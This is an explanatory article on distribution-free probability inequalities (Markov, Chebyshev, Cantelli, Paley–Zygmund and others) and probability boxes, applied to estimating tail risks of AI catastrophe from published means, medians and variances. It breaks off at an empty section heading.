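# Bounding the probability of AI catastrophe from means, variances and other summary statistics

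## What the summary figures describe and what a bound on them limits

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe rarely publish everything they believe. A survey report may give only the median answer, a risk model may give an average yearly loss with a range around it, and an experiment may give a mean and a standard deviation. Readers often want to know the chance of the worst outcomes instead. Probability theory has inequalities, some from the nineteenth century, that use a few summary figures to bound that chance without assuming anything about the shape of the full distribution.

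Authors define "catastrophe" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public, defines it as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Other estimates concern extinction or financial losses.

### The terms, with a small example

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain. For example, the yearly loss from a hypothetical hazard might be zero in 90% of years, $10 million in 9% and $100 million in 1%. These values and their probabilities make up the variable's distribution. The cumulative distribution gives the probability that the loss is no larger than a given amount. Here it is 90% at zero, 99% at $10 million and 100% at $100 million.

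The mean is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9, or $1.9 million a year. The median is the middle value, with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Here it is zero. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, 105.39 here, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about $10.3 million. A moment is the average of a power of a quantity. The mean is the first moment, and the variance is the second moment (109) minus the square of the mean (3.61).

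A tail probability is the probability that a quantity reaches or exceeds a stated high threshold. For this hazard, it is 10% for a threshold of $10 million and 1% for a threshold of $100 million.

Suppose an analyst knows only that the mean annual loss is $1.9 million and that losses cannot be negative. Each percentage point of probability on losses of $100 million or more adds at least $1 million to the mean, so this tail probability cannot exceed 1.9%. This is a case of Markov's inequality. The bound is distribution-free, because it holds for every distribution of non-negative losses with that mean. It is also sharp, because a hazard that costs $100 million in 1.9% of years and nothing in the rest has the same mean and reaches the bound, so no one can lower it without more information. A distribution that reaches a sharp bound is called an extremal distribution. A hazard that costs $1.9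 million every year also has that mean but never causes a $100 million loss, so the mean alone leaves the tail probability anywhere from zero to 1.9%.

### Four quantities behind the published figures

What such a limit means depends on what the random variable is, and published AI risk figures describe at least four different things.

The summary figures may describe the catastrophe itself, treated as a random variable that equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The mean of this variable is the probability of the catastrophe, a standard identity that *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) uses to build its account of uncertain probabilities. The variable's only tail is the value 1, so the tail probability equals the mean, and an inequality that starts from the mean only gives back the probability already known. The variance adds no information,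 since it equals p(1 − p) for an event of probability p.

A survey instead collects credences, the probabilities that individual people assign to an event. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked experts how likely an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was by the end of 2050, and the published 62% was the median of their answers. The tail of such a distribution is the group of respondents who answered at or above some level. Suppose that 100 respondents give a mean answer of 10% to some question. At most 20 of them can have said 50% or more, because 21 such answers would bring the mean to at least 10.5%. This bound limits the share of respondents who gave high answers, but it doesn't limit the chance of catastrophe. It also extends to other experts only if they resemble the respondents.

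A single person or model can also have a distribution over risk levels, meaning a spread of possible values for the probability of catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter of a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how modellers then fit a curve to the estimates and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the parameters and combines them. If the output is a probability of catastrophe, the upper tail of its distribution contains the high risk levels, and a bound limits how much probability the modeller can assign to them.

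Finally, the quantity can be the size of the loss, in deaths or dollars. The tail probability is then the chance of a loss at or above some threshold, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask about the worst case. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each spread probability over levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, during the next five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will be $93 billion or more by 2031. A threshold also turns a loss into a yes/no event. "More than 10% of people die" is a tail of the number of deaths, so here an inequality can limit the probability of the catastrophe, given a trustworthy mean for the deaths.

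The main formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) yields a distribution for the *expected* annual harm, which describes the modellers' uncertainty about the average rather than the range of harm that could occur in a given year. Suppose a modeller knows for certain that a hazard costs $100 billion in one year out of a hundred, on average, and nothing otherwise. The modeller's distribution for expected annual harm is a single point at $1 billion, but the chance of losing $100 billion next year is still 1%. The paper acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm.

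### The mean of an uncertain risk is the risk

It is easy to make a mistake with a distribution over risk levels. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%, and 10% confident that it is 50%. What probability should she give to the catastrophe?

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 0.09% + 5% = 5.09%

The general rule is to take the mean of the distribution over risk levels, multiplying each level by the confidence in it and adding the products. *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 2013) gives the standard reason for accepting this rule, which is that a person whose probability differed from the mean would be rationally bound to bet against himself. Suppose our believer quotes 0.1% because she thinks that level is by far the most likely. She then sells for $1 a contract that pays $1,000 if the catastrophe occurs. By her own distribution, she will pay out $50.90 on average,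 so she should be willing to buy the contract back for nearly that much, and anyone who trades with her can keep the difference. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but she would use the same probability to decide how much to spend on prevention.

Kyburg uses a die that may be loaded to answer the objection that averaging mixes risk levels, which are facts about the world like frequencies, with confidence, which is a state of mind. A gambler must decide whether to bet that the tenth toss will show a two. The payoff depends on that toss, and the long-run frequency matters only as a guide to what to believe about it. So the gambler's uncertainty about the loading affects the bet only through the average.

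A more practical objection is that the mean is misleading, because in the example there is a 90% chance that the risk is tiny, and 5.09% is neither of the levels she believes in. The 90% chance is worth knowing about, but replacing the mean with a "typical" value does not work. Some forecasters combine different people's estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, a rule that has reasonable defenders for that purpose. Applied to one person's beliefs, it turns 0.1% and 50% into about 0.2%, and she would again sell for $2 a contract that she expects to cost her $50.90.

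The unlikely hypothesis supplies about 98% of the total, and an unlikely hypothesis can supply most of the total even when nobody has written it down. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the probability rises to just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. The correction matters only for very small estimates, since a published 10% might become 10.001%.

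The spread shows how much new information could change the estimate. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, gives the example of a coin from a gambler's basement, with an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Anyone forced to bet on the next toss must treat it as fair, just like a coin from the street, but new information could shift the belief about the basement coin. In the catastrophe example, it could shift the estimate from 5.09% to 0.1% or to 50%, which is a good reason to pay for research that would show which is right. A bound on the tail of the risk levels ("at most a 10% chance that the risk is 50% or more") therefore describes how unsettled the estimate is, but doesn't lower the 5.09%.

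By choosing which contingencies to consider, a person can produce almost any spread of risk levels with the same probability for the event, a point Pearl credits to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Our believer has 10% of her confidence at risk levels of 50% or more. A second person, who never splits the question up, has a single level of 5.09%, and so has no confidence at 50% or more. A third imagines finding out whether the catastrophe will occur, which makes the possible levels 0 and 100%, and has 5.09% of her confidence at 100%. All three are within the limit set by the mean, 5.09/50 or about 10.2%, and all three should make the same bets on the event today. Two people's shares of confidence at high risk levels are not comparable without some rule about which contingencies count, and Pearl's rule admits only causes of the event or of the observations so far.

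### Variability, ignorance and the choice of a curve

All of this assumes that the believer has a complete distribution. Many risk analysts would say that they do not have one and should not make one up. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, separate variability, which comes from real differences or chance in the world, from partial ignorance, which comes from poor measurement or limited knowledge. When it is unknown whether a coin is fair, more tosses will reduce that ignorance but not the variability of the results. Other writers call variability and ignorance aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and Ferson (2014), in *Uncertainty*, lists both sets of names. Cybercrime losses vary a good deal from year to year, whereas uncertainty about a catastrophe that has never happened comes much more from ignorance.

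The usual way to handle ignorance about a quantity is to assume a probability distribution for it. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked a mailing list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied said only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, mostly a simulation that treats all values in each range as equally likely. That simulation makes products near the middle of the range look much more probable than products near the ends, and nothing in the problem supports that.

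The error can be large. In another of Ferson's problems, one factor lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the other follows a known distribution with a median of 5. The simulation gives about a 15% chance that the product falls below 1. But if the first factor is 0.2, the chance is 50%, because the product is below 1 whenever the second factor is below 5.

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya generalise the complaint in *Whereof one cannot speak*. The uniform curve is one of infinitely many that fit a known minimum and maximum, and the choice among them matters most in the tails, where regulators tend to look. They propose computing with limits on the cumulative distribution, without specifying the curve. Defenders of the uniform choice reply that they are describing a state of knowledge, and that the most even distribution consistent with the facts is the best single representation of it. Ferson and colleagues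 accept this but deny that any single distribution can fully represent ignorance. They also acknowledge that their approach yields limits rather than a specific answer, and that it cannot use an analyst's sense that some values between the limits are more likely than others.

This disagreement with Kyburg and Pearl is real. Someone who assigns a credence to every possible risk level can average those levels, weighted by credence, into a single probability. But an analyst who will say only that the risk is between 1% and 10% has no weights for computing an average, and so can give only the range.

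### The inputs and the tightness of the bound

A distribution-free bound avoids guessing the shape of the distribution, but it can still be wrong if the mean is wrong. If the mean for the invented hazard is estimated from 20 years of records, there is an 82% chance that those years contain no $100 million loss. The average in such a record will typically be about $0.9 million, which gives a ceiling of about 0.9%, below the true tail probability of 1%. The inequality is valid, but the conclusion is false because the estimated mean is too low. Anyone using a bound on AI risk therefore has to check whether the figures that went into it are right.

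Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and weaknesses in each kind of input. Benchmark scores indicate that a capability exists but don't measure how likely anyone is to use it or what would result. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records often lack the detail to show what the AI contributed. Expert judgement depends on both sources, because experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on.

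Even a sharp bound can be too loose to use. With the correct mean, the ceiling on the probability of a loss of $100 million or more was 1.9%, while the true probability was 1%. For a loss of $50 million or more, the ceiling is 3.8% and the true probability is still 1%. That ceiling is low enough for an insurer who can accept a 5% chance of such a loss. But a regulator whose limit is 0.1% cannot tell from it whether the risk is acceptable, because the true probability could be anywhere from zero to 38 times that limit.

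## The inequalities of Markov, Chebyshev and Cantelli

A mean alone can give an upper bound on a tail probability, as it did for the hazard that costs $1.9 million a year on average. If the standard deviation is also known, two more inequalities apply, and their bounds fall much faster as the threshold rises. Below, X is the uncertain quantity, μ, σ and σ² are its mean, standard deviation and variance, and P( ) is the probability of the event in the brackets.

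### Markov's inequality

For a quantity that cannot be negative, and any threshold a greater than zero,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ / a

To prove this, we round X down, replacing every value of a or more with a and every smaller value with zero. Rounding down cannot raise the mean, so the rounded quantity has a mean of at most μ. That mean is a × P(X ≥ a), because the rounded quantity equals a with probability P(X ≥ a) and is otherwise zero. Dividing both sides of a × P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ by a gives the inequality.

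If X takes only the values 0 and a, the rounding changes nothing and the two sides are equal. The extremal distribution therefore has probability μ/a at the threshold and the rest at zero. (This needs a to be at least μ. For lower thresholds the ceiling is above 100% and useless.)

Markov's inequality also gives a lower bound on the mean when a report states only the median. A non-negative quantity is at or above its median with probability at least ½, so μ divided by the median must be at least ½. The mean is therefore at least half the median, though it can be any number of times larger than the median.

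### Chebyshev's inequality

Chebyshev's inequality allows negative values and uses the standard deviation. For any distance t greater than zero,

P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ² / t²

The squared deviation (X − μ)² is never negative, and its mean is the variance. X lies at least t away from its mean exactly when the squared deviation is at least t², so by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most the variance divided by t². If t is k standard deviations, the bound is 1/k². Therefore, at most a quarter of any distribution lies two or more standard deviations from the mean, and at most a ninth lies three or more away.

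This bound is also sharp. For any k ≥ 1, equality holds when a distribution puts probability 1/(2k²) at k standard deviations above the mean, the same probability at k standard deviations below, and the rest at the mean.

### Cantelli's inequality

Half of the extreme outcomes in that distribution are extremely low values. Someone who wants to bound the chance of a huge loss has no use for those, and Cantelli's inequality leaves them out:

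P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

The proof adds a constant u, zero or more, to the deviation before squaring it. If X − μ is at least t, then X − μ + u is at least t + u, and its square is at least (t + u)². The mean of (X − μ + u)² is σ² + u², because the cross term 2u(X − μ) averages to zero. Markov's inequality then gives

P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (t + u)²

With u = 0, this is Chebyshev's bound. The inequality holds for every u, so we can choose the u that minimizes the right-hand side. Setting the derivative to zero gives u(t + u) = σ² + u², which simplifies to u = σ²/t. Substituting that value gives Cantelli's formula.

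Cantelli's bound is much lower than Chebyshev's near the mean but only slightly lower far from it. At one standard deviation from the mean, Chebyshev's bound is 100% and Cantelli's is 50%. At three, they are 11.1% and 10%. Applying the 50% bound to each side of the mean also shows that the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

The proof shows what the extremal distribution must look like. For the two sides to be equal, the squared quantity can only ever be 0 or (t + u)², so X can take only two values in all:

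X = μ + t, with probability σ² / (σ² + t²)

X = μ − σ²/t, with probability t² / (σ² + t²)

The upper value is farther from the mean and less likely than the lower one. Weighted by their probabilities, the deviations t and −σ²/t average to zero, so the distribution has the required mean. Their squares average to σ², the required variance. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) proves that no other distribution attains the bound.

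These inequalities are not all named after the people who found them first. The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published Chebyshev's inequality in 1853, in a discussion of least squares, and Pafnuty Chebyshev proved it independently in 1867 by a slightly more direct argument. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Bienaymé was modest about his achievements and made no great effort to assert his priority. Chebyshev acknowledged him in 1874. Markov's inequality also appears in the work of Chebyshev, who was Andrey Markov's teacher. Francesco Paolo Cantelli published the one-sided inequality in 1928, but it attracted little notice. *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999) traces it to an exercise in a 1937 textbook and remarks that later textbooks mostly ignored it.

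### A worked example with deaths

A hypothetical hazard kills 1,000 people a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. How likely is a year with at least a million deaths?

Markov: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%

Cantelli: 20,000² / (20,000² + 999,000²) ≈ 0.04%

The ceiling falls from one year in 1,000 to about one in 2,500 because the standard deviation rules out Markov's worst case. A hazard that kills a million people in 0.1% of years and nobody otherwise has the right mean, but its standard deviation, about 31,600, is too high. Cantelli's worst case matches both the mean and the standard deviation, with a million deaths in 0.04% of years and about 600 in each of the remaining years.

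Markov's bound is sometimes lower than Cantelli's. For a threshold of 100,000 deaths, Markov gives 1% and Cantelli gives 3.9%, because Cantelli's inequality allows negative values. Its extremal distribution for this threshold has about −3,000 deaths in an ordinary year. Markov's bound is the lower one for thresholds between the mean and μ + σ²/μ, or 401,000 deaths here, above which Cantelli's is lower. When X cannot be negative, the lower of the two is a sharp bound given both the mean and the standard deviation. Where that is Markov's bound, no distribution reaches it exactly, but some come arbitrarily close by adding a tiny chance of an even larger loss to bring the standard deviation up to 20,000.

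For a yes/no event with probability p, Markov's inequality only gives back p, and so does Cantelli's. The variance is p(1 − p) and the threshold of 1 lies 1 − p above the mean, so Cantelli's ceiling is

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²] = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A variable that is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise takes only two values, and its distribution attains the Markov and Cantelli bounds, so both equal the event's probability, p. Chebyshev's inequality gives a slightly higher upper bound of p/(1 − p), which is 11.1% when p is 10%.

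### Sharp bounds as optimisation problems

Each proof so far used a trick, and it isn't obvious which trick would work when we know three moments, or one moment and a cap. Bertsimas and Popescu describe a method that replaces these tricks with a search.

The direct version of the problem is to find, among all distributions with the known moments, the one with the most probability in the tail. The tail probability is a sum of the unknown probabilities, and each moment is a sum of them multiplied by fixed numbers, so the objective and the constraints are both linear. The problem is therefore a linear programme with infinitely many variables.

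The second version searches over polynomials. The indicator of the tail is the function that equals 1 when x is at or above the threshold and 0 when it is below. Its average is the tail probability. If a polynomial g(x) is nowhere below the indicator, its average is a valid ceiling on the tail probability, and we can compute that average from the moments alone. For example, the average of g(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² is c₀ + c₁μ + c₂(σ² + μ²). The best ceiling comes from the polynomial with the smallest average among those that are nowhere below the indicator.

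Markov's inequality uses the straight line x/a, which is never below the indicator as long as x cannot be negative. The line's average is μ/a. If the standard deviation is known, parabolas can also be used. For the hazard with 1,000 deaths a year, the crude choice (x/1,000,000)² has an average of 401,000,000 divided by 10¹², or 0.04010%. The best parabola touches zero at about 600 deaths instead of at zero, and its average is Cantelli's ceiling, 0.04006%. A reader can check a bound of this kind without repeating the search, by confirming that the polynomial is never below the indicator and calculating its average.

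The polynomial search cannot give a lower number than the distribution search, because the average of a valid polynomial is never below the tail probability of a valid distribution. Keiiti Isii and Samuel Karlin showed independently in 1960 that the two searches give the same answer, except in some cases where the moments are at the very edge of what is possible. An extremal distribution, where one exists, can have probability only at points where the best polynomial touches the indicator. Markov's line touches it at 0 and a, and Cantelli's parabola touches it at μ − σ²/t and μ + t. Worst cases often have only two or three values because a polynomial of low degree cannot touch the indicator in many places.

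Bertsimas and Popescu recount that Chebyshev posed the general problem in 1874 and that Markov solved it ten years later in his doctoral thesis, using continued fractions. They show that for a single quantity with any number of known moments, the sharp bound is the solution of one semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. They also give explicit formulas for up to three moments.

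Bounds are harder to compute for several quantities at once, such as deaths and financial damage. Bertsimas and Popescu give an efficient method for when the means, variances and covariances are known and the quantities can take any value, positive or negative. If the quantities cannot be negative, as with losses, or if third moments are also known, the general problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. An analyst can still get a valid ceiling by ignoring the fact that losses cannot be negative, but it may be higher than necessary.

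### Lower bounds on the tail

A ceiling is compatible with a tail probability of zero. Some summary figures also give a floor, and the simplest comes from a mean and a cap. Suppose X never exceeds a cap B. Outcomes below the threshold a are worth less than a, and the others are worth at most B, so the mean cannot exceed a × (1 − P(X ≥ a)) + B × P(X ≥ a). Rearranging gives

P(X ≥ a) ≥ (μ − a) / (B − a)

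If 100 survey respondents give a mean answer of 10%, at least 6 of them must have answered 5% or more, because (10 − 5)/(100 − 5) is 5.3%, which rounds up to 6 people. This floor is above zero only for thresholds below the mean, and it is tiny when the cap is high. For the hazard with 1,000 deaths a year and a cap of 8 billion, the world population, the chance of 500 or more deaths is at least 1 in 16 million.

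The Paley–Zygmund inequality, named after Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund, replaces the cap with the variance. For a non-negative X and any fraction θ between 0 and 1,

P(X > θμ) ≥ (1 − θ)² μ² / (σ² + μ²)

Outcomes up to θμ contribute at most θμ to the mean, so the outcomes above it contribute at least (1 − θ)μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this contribution is at most the square root of the product of the average of X² and P(X > θμ). Squaring both sides and dividing by the average of X², which is σ² + μ², gives the result. For the same hazard and θ = ½, the floor on the probability of more than 500 deaths in a year is 0.062%, or one year in 1,600. That is about 10,000 times the floor from the mean and the cap. Applying Cantelli's inequality to the lower tail gives a very slightly higher floor.

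Neither floor works for thresholds above the mean, where catastrophes are, but a large standard deviation still implies that some of these thresholds can be reached. If X were always below some level a, X² would be less than aX whenever X was positive, so the average of X² would be less than aμ. Our hazard has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, so the average of X² is 401 million. This equals aμ when a = 401,000, so a year with at least 401,000 deaths must be possible.

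The minimum probability of such years depends on the cap, B. The smallest possible value of P(X ≥ a) is (E[X²] − aμ) / (B(B − a)), where E[X²] is the average of X². If the hazard could never kill more than 10 million people, the chance of a year with 100,000 deaths or more would be at least 3 in a million. With a cap of 8 billion, the minimum drops to about 5 in a trillion, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss is then enough to produce the standard deviation.

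### Extra assumptions about shape

Most analysts would be willing to assume something about the distribution's shape. Ion and colleagues collect sharp bounds under several such assumptions, and the table below applies them to a threshold above the mean. The first column of numbers gives the upper bound on the tail probability at three standard deviations. The other two give the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, at which the bound falls to 1% and to one in a million. The last row is an exact probability, not a bound.

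| Assumption | Tail at 3 standard deviations | Distance for 1% | Distance for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cantelli) | 10% | 9.95 | 1,000 |
| Symmetric | 5.6% | 7.1 | 707 |
| Single peak | 4.4% | 6.6 | 667 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.5% | 4.7 | 471 |
| Normal curve | 0.135% | 2.3 | 4.75 |

A distribution has a single peak if its density rises to a most likely value and then falls. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the first inequality for such distributions in 1823, before Bienaymé, using distances from the peak. In 1980 Vysochanskij and Petunin extended it to distances from the mean. Their two-sided result multiplies Chebyshev's bound by 4/9 for thresholds far enough from the mean. At three standard deviations the new bound is 4/81, just under 5%, and Pukelsheim (1994) calls this the 3σ rule.

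The factor 4/9 comes from requiring the loss to have a single peak at zero. Suppose we know the average of the squared loss and want as much probability as possible at or beyond a threshold v. The single peak rules out putting that probability exactly at v, as in Markov's worst case, because the density at any smaller loss has to be at least as high as the density at v. Ion and colleagues show that the best we can do is to spread some probability evenly between zero and 1.5v and leave the rest at zero. An even spread over that range has an average square of 0.75v², so the amount we can spread is 4/3 times the known average square divided by v². A third of this amount lies beyond v, which is 4/9 of what we could have put at v without the restriction.

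Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, use Cantelli's argument to bound a single tail. They add a shift u, apply the two-sided inequality for single-peaked distributions, and find that the best shift is again σ²/t. For any threshold at least 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, the resulting bound is 4/9 of Cantelli's.

Assuming a single peak multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9, which makes little difference when the goal is a very small probability. The bound is 1/(1 + k²) at k standard deviations above the mean, so a one-in-a-million guarantee needs a threshold about 1,000 standard deviations out, or about 667 with a single peak. For the hazard that averages 1,000 deaths a year, the threshold is about 20 million deaths without the single-peak assumption and about 13 million with it. From the mean alone, it would be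 a billion.

A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation cannot be right, because it gives a 48% chance of a negative number of deaths. It would also put the one-in-a-million level at only 96,000 deaths, and would give a year with a million deaths a probability with more than 500 zeros after the decimal point. Nearly all of the apparent safety in the last row of the table comes from the precise shape of the curve, which a mean and a standard deviation give no evidence for.

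The single-peak assumption is much weaker than normality, but it is false for the hazard that costs $1.9 million a year on average, whose yearly loss is always zero, $10 million or $100 million. Cantelli's ceiling for a loss of $100 million or more is 1.08%, close to the true 1%. Someone who assumed a single peak would multiply that ceiling by 4/9 and get 0.48%, less than half the true probability.

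Mercadier and Strobel defend the assumption for share prices. They tested the returns of 1,748 firms, after adjusting for changes in volatility, and found that 96% of quarterly samples were compatible with a single peak and 54% with a normal curve. But a quarter has only about 60 trading days, so such a test would almost never detect a second bump containing one day in 2,500. For catastrophic losses, people worry about such a second bump. A dangerous process that is either contained early or not contained at all would produce one.

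### Higher moments

Markov's inequality works for any power of a non-negative quantity, so every additional moment gives another ceiling. The most familiar example uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation divided by σ⁴. If the kurtosis is κ, then

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ κ / k⁴

The kurtosis bound, κ/k⁴, falls with the fourth power of the distance from the mean instead of the square, so it is tighter than Chebyshev's once k² exceeds κ. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If we knew only that a distribution's kurtosis was at most 3, we could guarantee that the probability of a value at least about 42 standard deviations from the mean was no more than one in a million. With Chebyshev's inequality, we would need 1,000 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

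A kurtosis of 3 is a strong assumption, however, because rare disasters make the kurtosis very large. Cantelli's worst case for a million deaths has a kurtosis of about 2,500, and the two-valued distribution whose rare value is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean has one of about a million. For the hazard in the example, the kurtosis must be at least about 400, since deaths cannot be negative and the standard deviation is 20 times the mean. Showing that it was at most 1,000 would lower the upper bound on the probability of a million deaths from 0.04% to 0.016%. But showing this would require already knowing a good deal about the rare events, and for some kinds of loss the higher moments are infinite.

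The formula κ/k⁴ is easy to use but is not generally sharp. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (2026) derives the sharp one-sided bound from the polynomial search. Each known moment adds one adjustable coefficient to the polynomial. If the mean, the variance and a limit on the kurtosis are known but the third moment is not, the fourth-degree polynomials in the search cannot have an x³ term, because the average of that term cannot be computed. Knowing the third moment would allow the term and could lower the bound.

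### Whether the worst cases are realistic

A common objection to Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities is that only very strange distributions attain their bounds. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) reports the complaint that these are "pathological distributions that abuse the unboundedness of the underlying support", where the support is the range of values a quantity can take. The objection is fair for many business problems. Demand for a newspaper doesn't jump between two values, and a shop that stocked up for such a case would waste money.

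Their remedy is to describe the spread by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean without squaring. Call it d. Deviations above the mean and deviations below it must balance, so each side contributes d/2. Outcomes at or above a threshold a contribute at least (a − μ) × P(X ≥ a) to the upper side, and therefore

P(X ≥ a) ≤ d / (2(a − μ))

Roos and colleagues show that, for a quantity between zero and a known cap, this bound is sharp for thresholds more than a certain distance above the mean. Closer to the mean, a different formula applies. If d is unknown, using the value that makes the bound largest gives Markov's inequality again. They also give lower bounds on the probability, which stay above zero for thresholds a short distance above the mean. If our hazard had a mean absolute deviation of 1,500 deaths and a cap of 10 million, the chance of a year with 2,000 deaths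 or more would be at least 0.005%.

The worst cases for this ceiling are more varied than Cantelli's. The tail probability still sits exactly at the threshold, but the rest can be spread between zero and the mean in any way that gives the required mean and d, so ordinary years can look realistic. This answers only part of the objection, since the disasters are all still the same size.

The new ceiling isn't always lower than Cantelli's, either. For the hazard with 1,000 deaths a year and a threshold of a million, Cantelli's ceiling is 0.04%. A mean absolute deviation of 500 gives a lower ceiling, 0.025%, but a mean absolute deviation of 1,000 gives a higher one, 0.05%. Roos and colleagues compare the two ceilings for a quantity between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero and a mean absolute deviation of 0.25. Its standard deviation could be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, the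 new ceiling is 16.7%, while Cantelli's ranges from 10% to 31% depending on the standard deviation. An analyst who knows both measures of spread can use whichever ceiling is lower.

Roos and colleagues also recommend the mean absolute deviation because outliers affect it less than they affect the variance. That is an advantage when outliers are mostly errors or distractions, but a doubtful one here, because the outlier is what we want to know about. In Cantelli's worst case for a million deaths, the mean absolute deviation and the standard deviation would both be zero in a record that happened to miss the disaster.

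A more direct answer to the objection is that catastrophes often do look like Cantelli's worst case, in which about 600 people die in almost every year and a million die once in 2,500 years. A dam that almost never fails has losses of roughly this shape, and many people who worry about AI expect small harms in most years with a slight chance of an enormous one. A two-valued distribution is a simplification, but it is closer to what they fear than a smooth curve with a single peak.

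The objection about unlimited values doesn't apply to this example either. The worst case has only the values 600 and 1,000,000, so it is still possible when deaths can't be negative and are capped at any number above a million. Learning that no more than 8 billion people can die therefore doesn't lower the 0.04%.

The objection still partly applies when someone reads off ceilings at several thresholds, because each threshold has a different worst case. Cantelli's ceiling for two million deaths is 0.01%, but the hazard that attains the ceiling for one million never kills two million. Each ceiling is correct, and together they validly limit the whole distribution, but no single hazard attains all of them.

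## Probability boxes and combining uncertain steps

A probability box, or p-box, shows the limits for every threshold together. It consists of two curves, and the unknown cumulative distribution must lie between them. At each value x, the upper curve gives the highest possible probability that the quantity is x or less, and the lower curve gives the lowest. The tail probability, that the quantity exceeds x, is 1 minus this cumulative probability, so the lower curve determines its upper limit and the upper curve determines its lower limit.

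Probability boxes are useful for combining uncertain quantities. Most estimates of catastrophic risk add or multiply several such quantities, and an analyst who has a box for each input can compute a box for the result. For one quantity and one threshold, a box adds nothing to the inequalities already described.

### Building a box from a minimum, a maximum and a mean

Suppose a quantity has a minimum a, a maximum b and a mean μ, and let F(x) be the probability that it is x or less. Then

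F(x) ≤ (b − μ) / (b − x) for x below μ

F(x) ≥ (x − μ) / (x − a) for x above μ

Below the mean the lower curve is 0, and above it the upper curve is 1, because the quantity might always equal its mean.

The first formula restates the lower bound on the tail probability that follows from the mean and maximum. The second is Markov's inequality, applied to the amount by which the quantity exceeds its minimum. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) credits Rowe with first publishing this box, in 1988.

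*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) uses such a box for the cost of a livestock disease outbreak, which lies between 5 million and 20 million and has a mean of 10 million. The chance that the cost exceeds 15 million is at most 1 − (15 − 10)/(15 − 5), or 50%. The chance that it exceeds 8 million is at least 1 − (20 − 10)/(20 − 8), or about 17%.

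### Narrowing the box

Knowing the standard deviation narrows the box on both sides, by Cantelli's inequality. If the outbreak cost has a standard deviation of 2 million, the upper bound on the chance that it exceeds 15 million falls from 50% to 14%, and the lower bound on the chance that it exceeds 8 million rises from 17% to 50%.

A median forces both curves through one point. For the probability that an animal is infected, Iskandar uses only a range, from 0.0002 to 0.0032, and a median of 0.0016. The box then consists of two rectangles, with half the probability below the median and half above it. Any other quantile fixes the curves at its own level in the same way. Above the highest stated quantile, the upper bound on the tail probability stays constant up to the maximum. If an expert gives $1 billion as the 95th percentile of a loss and no higher quantile, the box still allows a 5% chance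 of the largest possible loss.

An analyst with several kinds of information can build a box from each and keep only the region where they overlap. The result is valid, but Ferson and colleagues warn that it may be wider than necessary. Suppose the outbreak cost had a median of 14 million as well as a mean of 10 million. The mean alone limits the chance of 18 million or more to 38%, and the median alone limits it to 50%, so the overlap gives 38%. But the median requires half the probability to lie at 14 million or above, and keeping the mean at 10 million then allows at most 12.5% at 18 million, with 37.5% at 14 million and 50% at 5 million.

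### Certain bounds and statistical bounds

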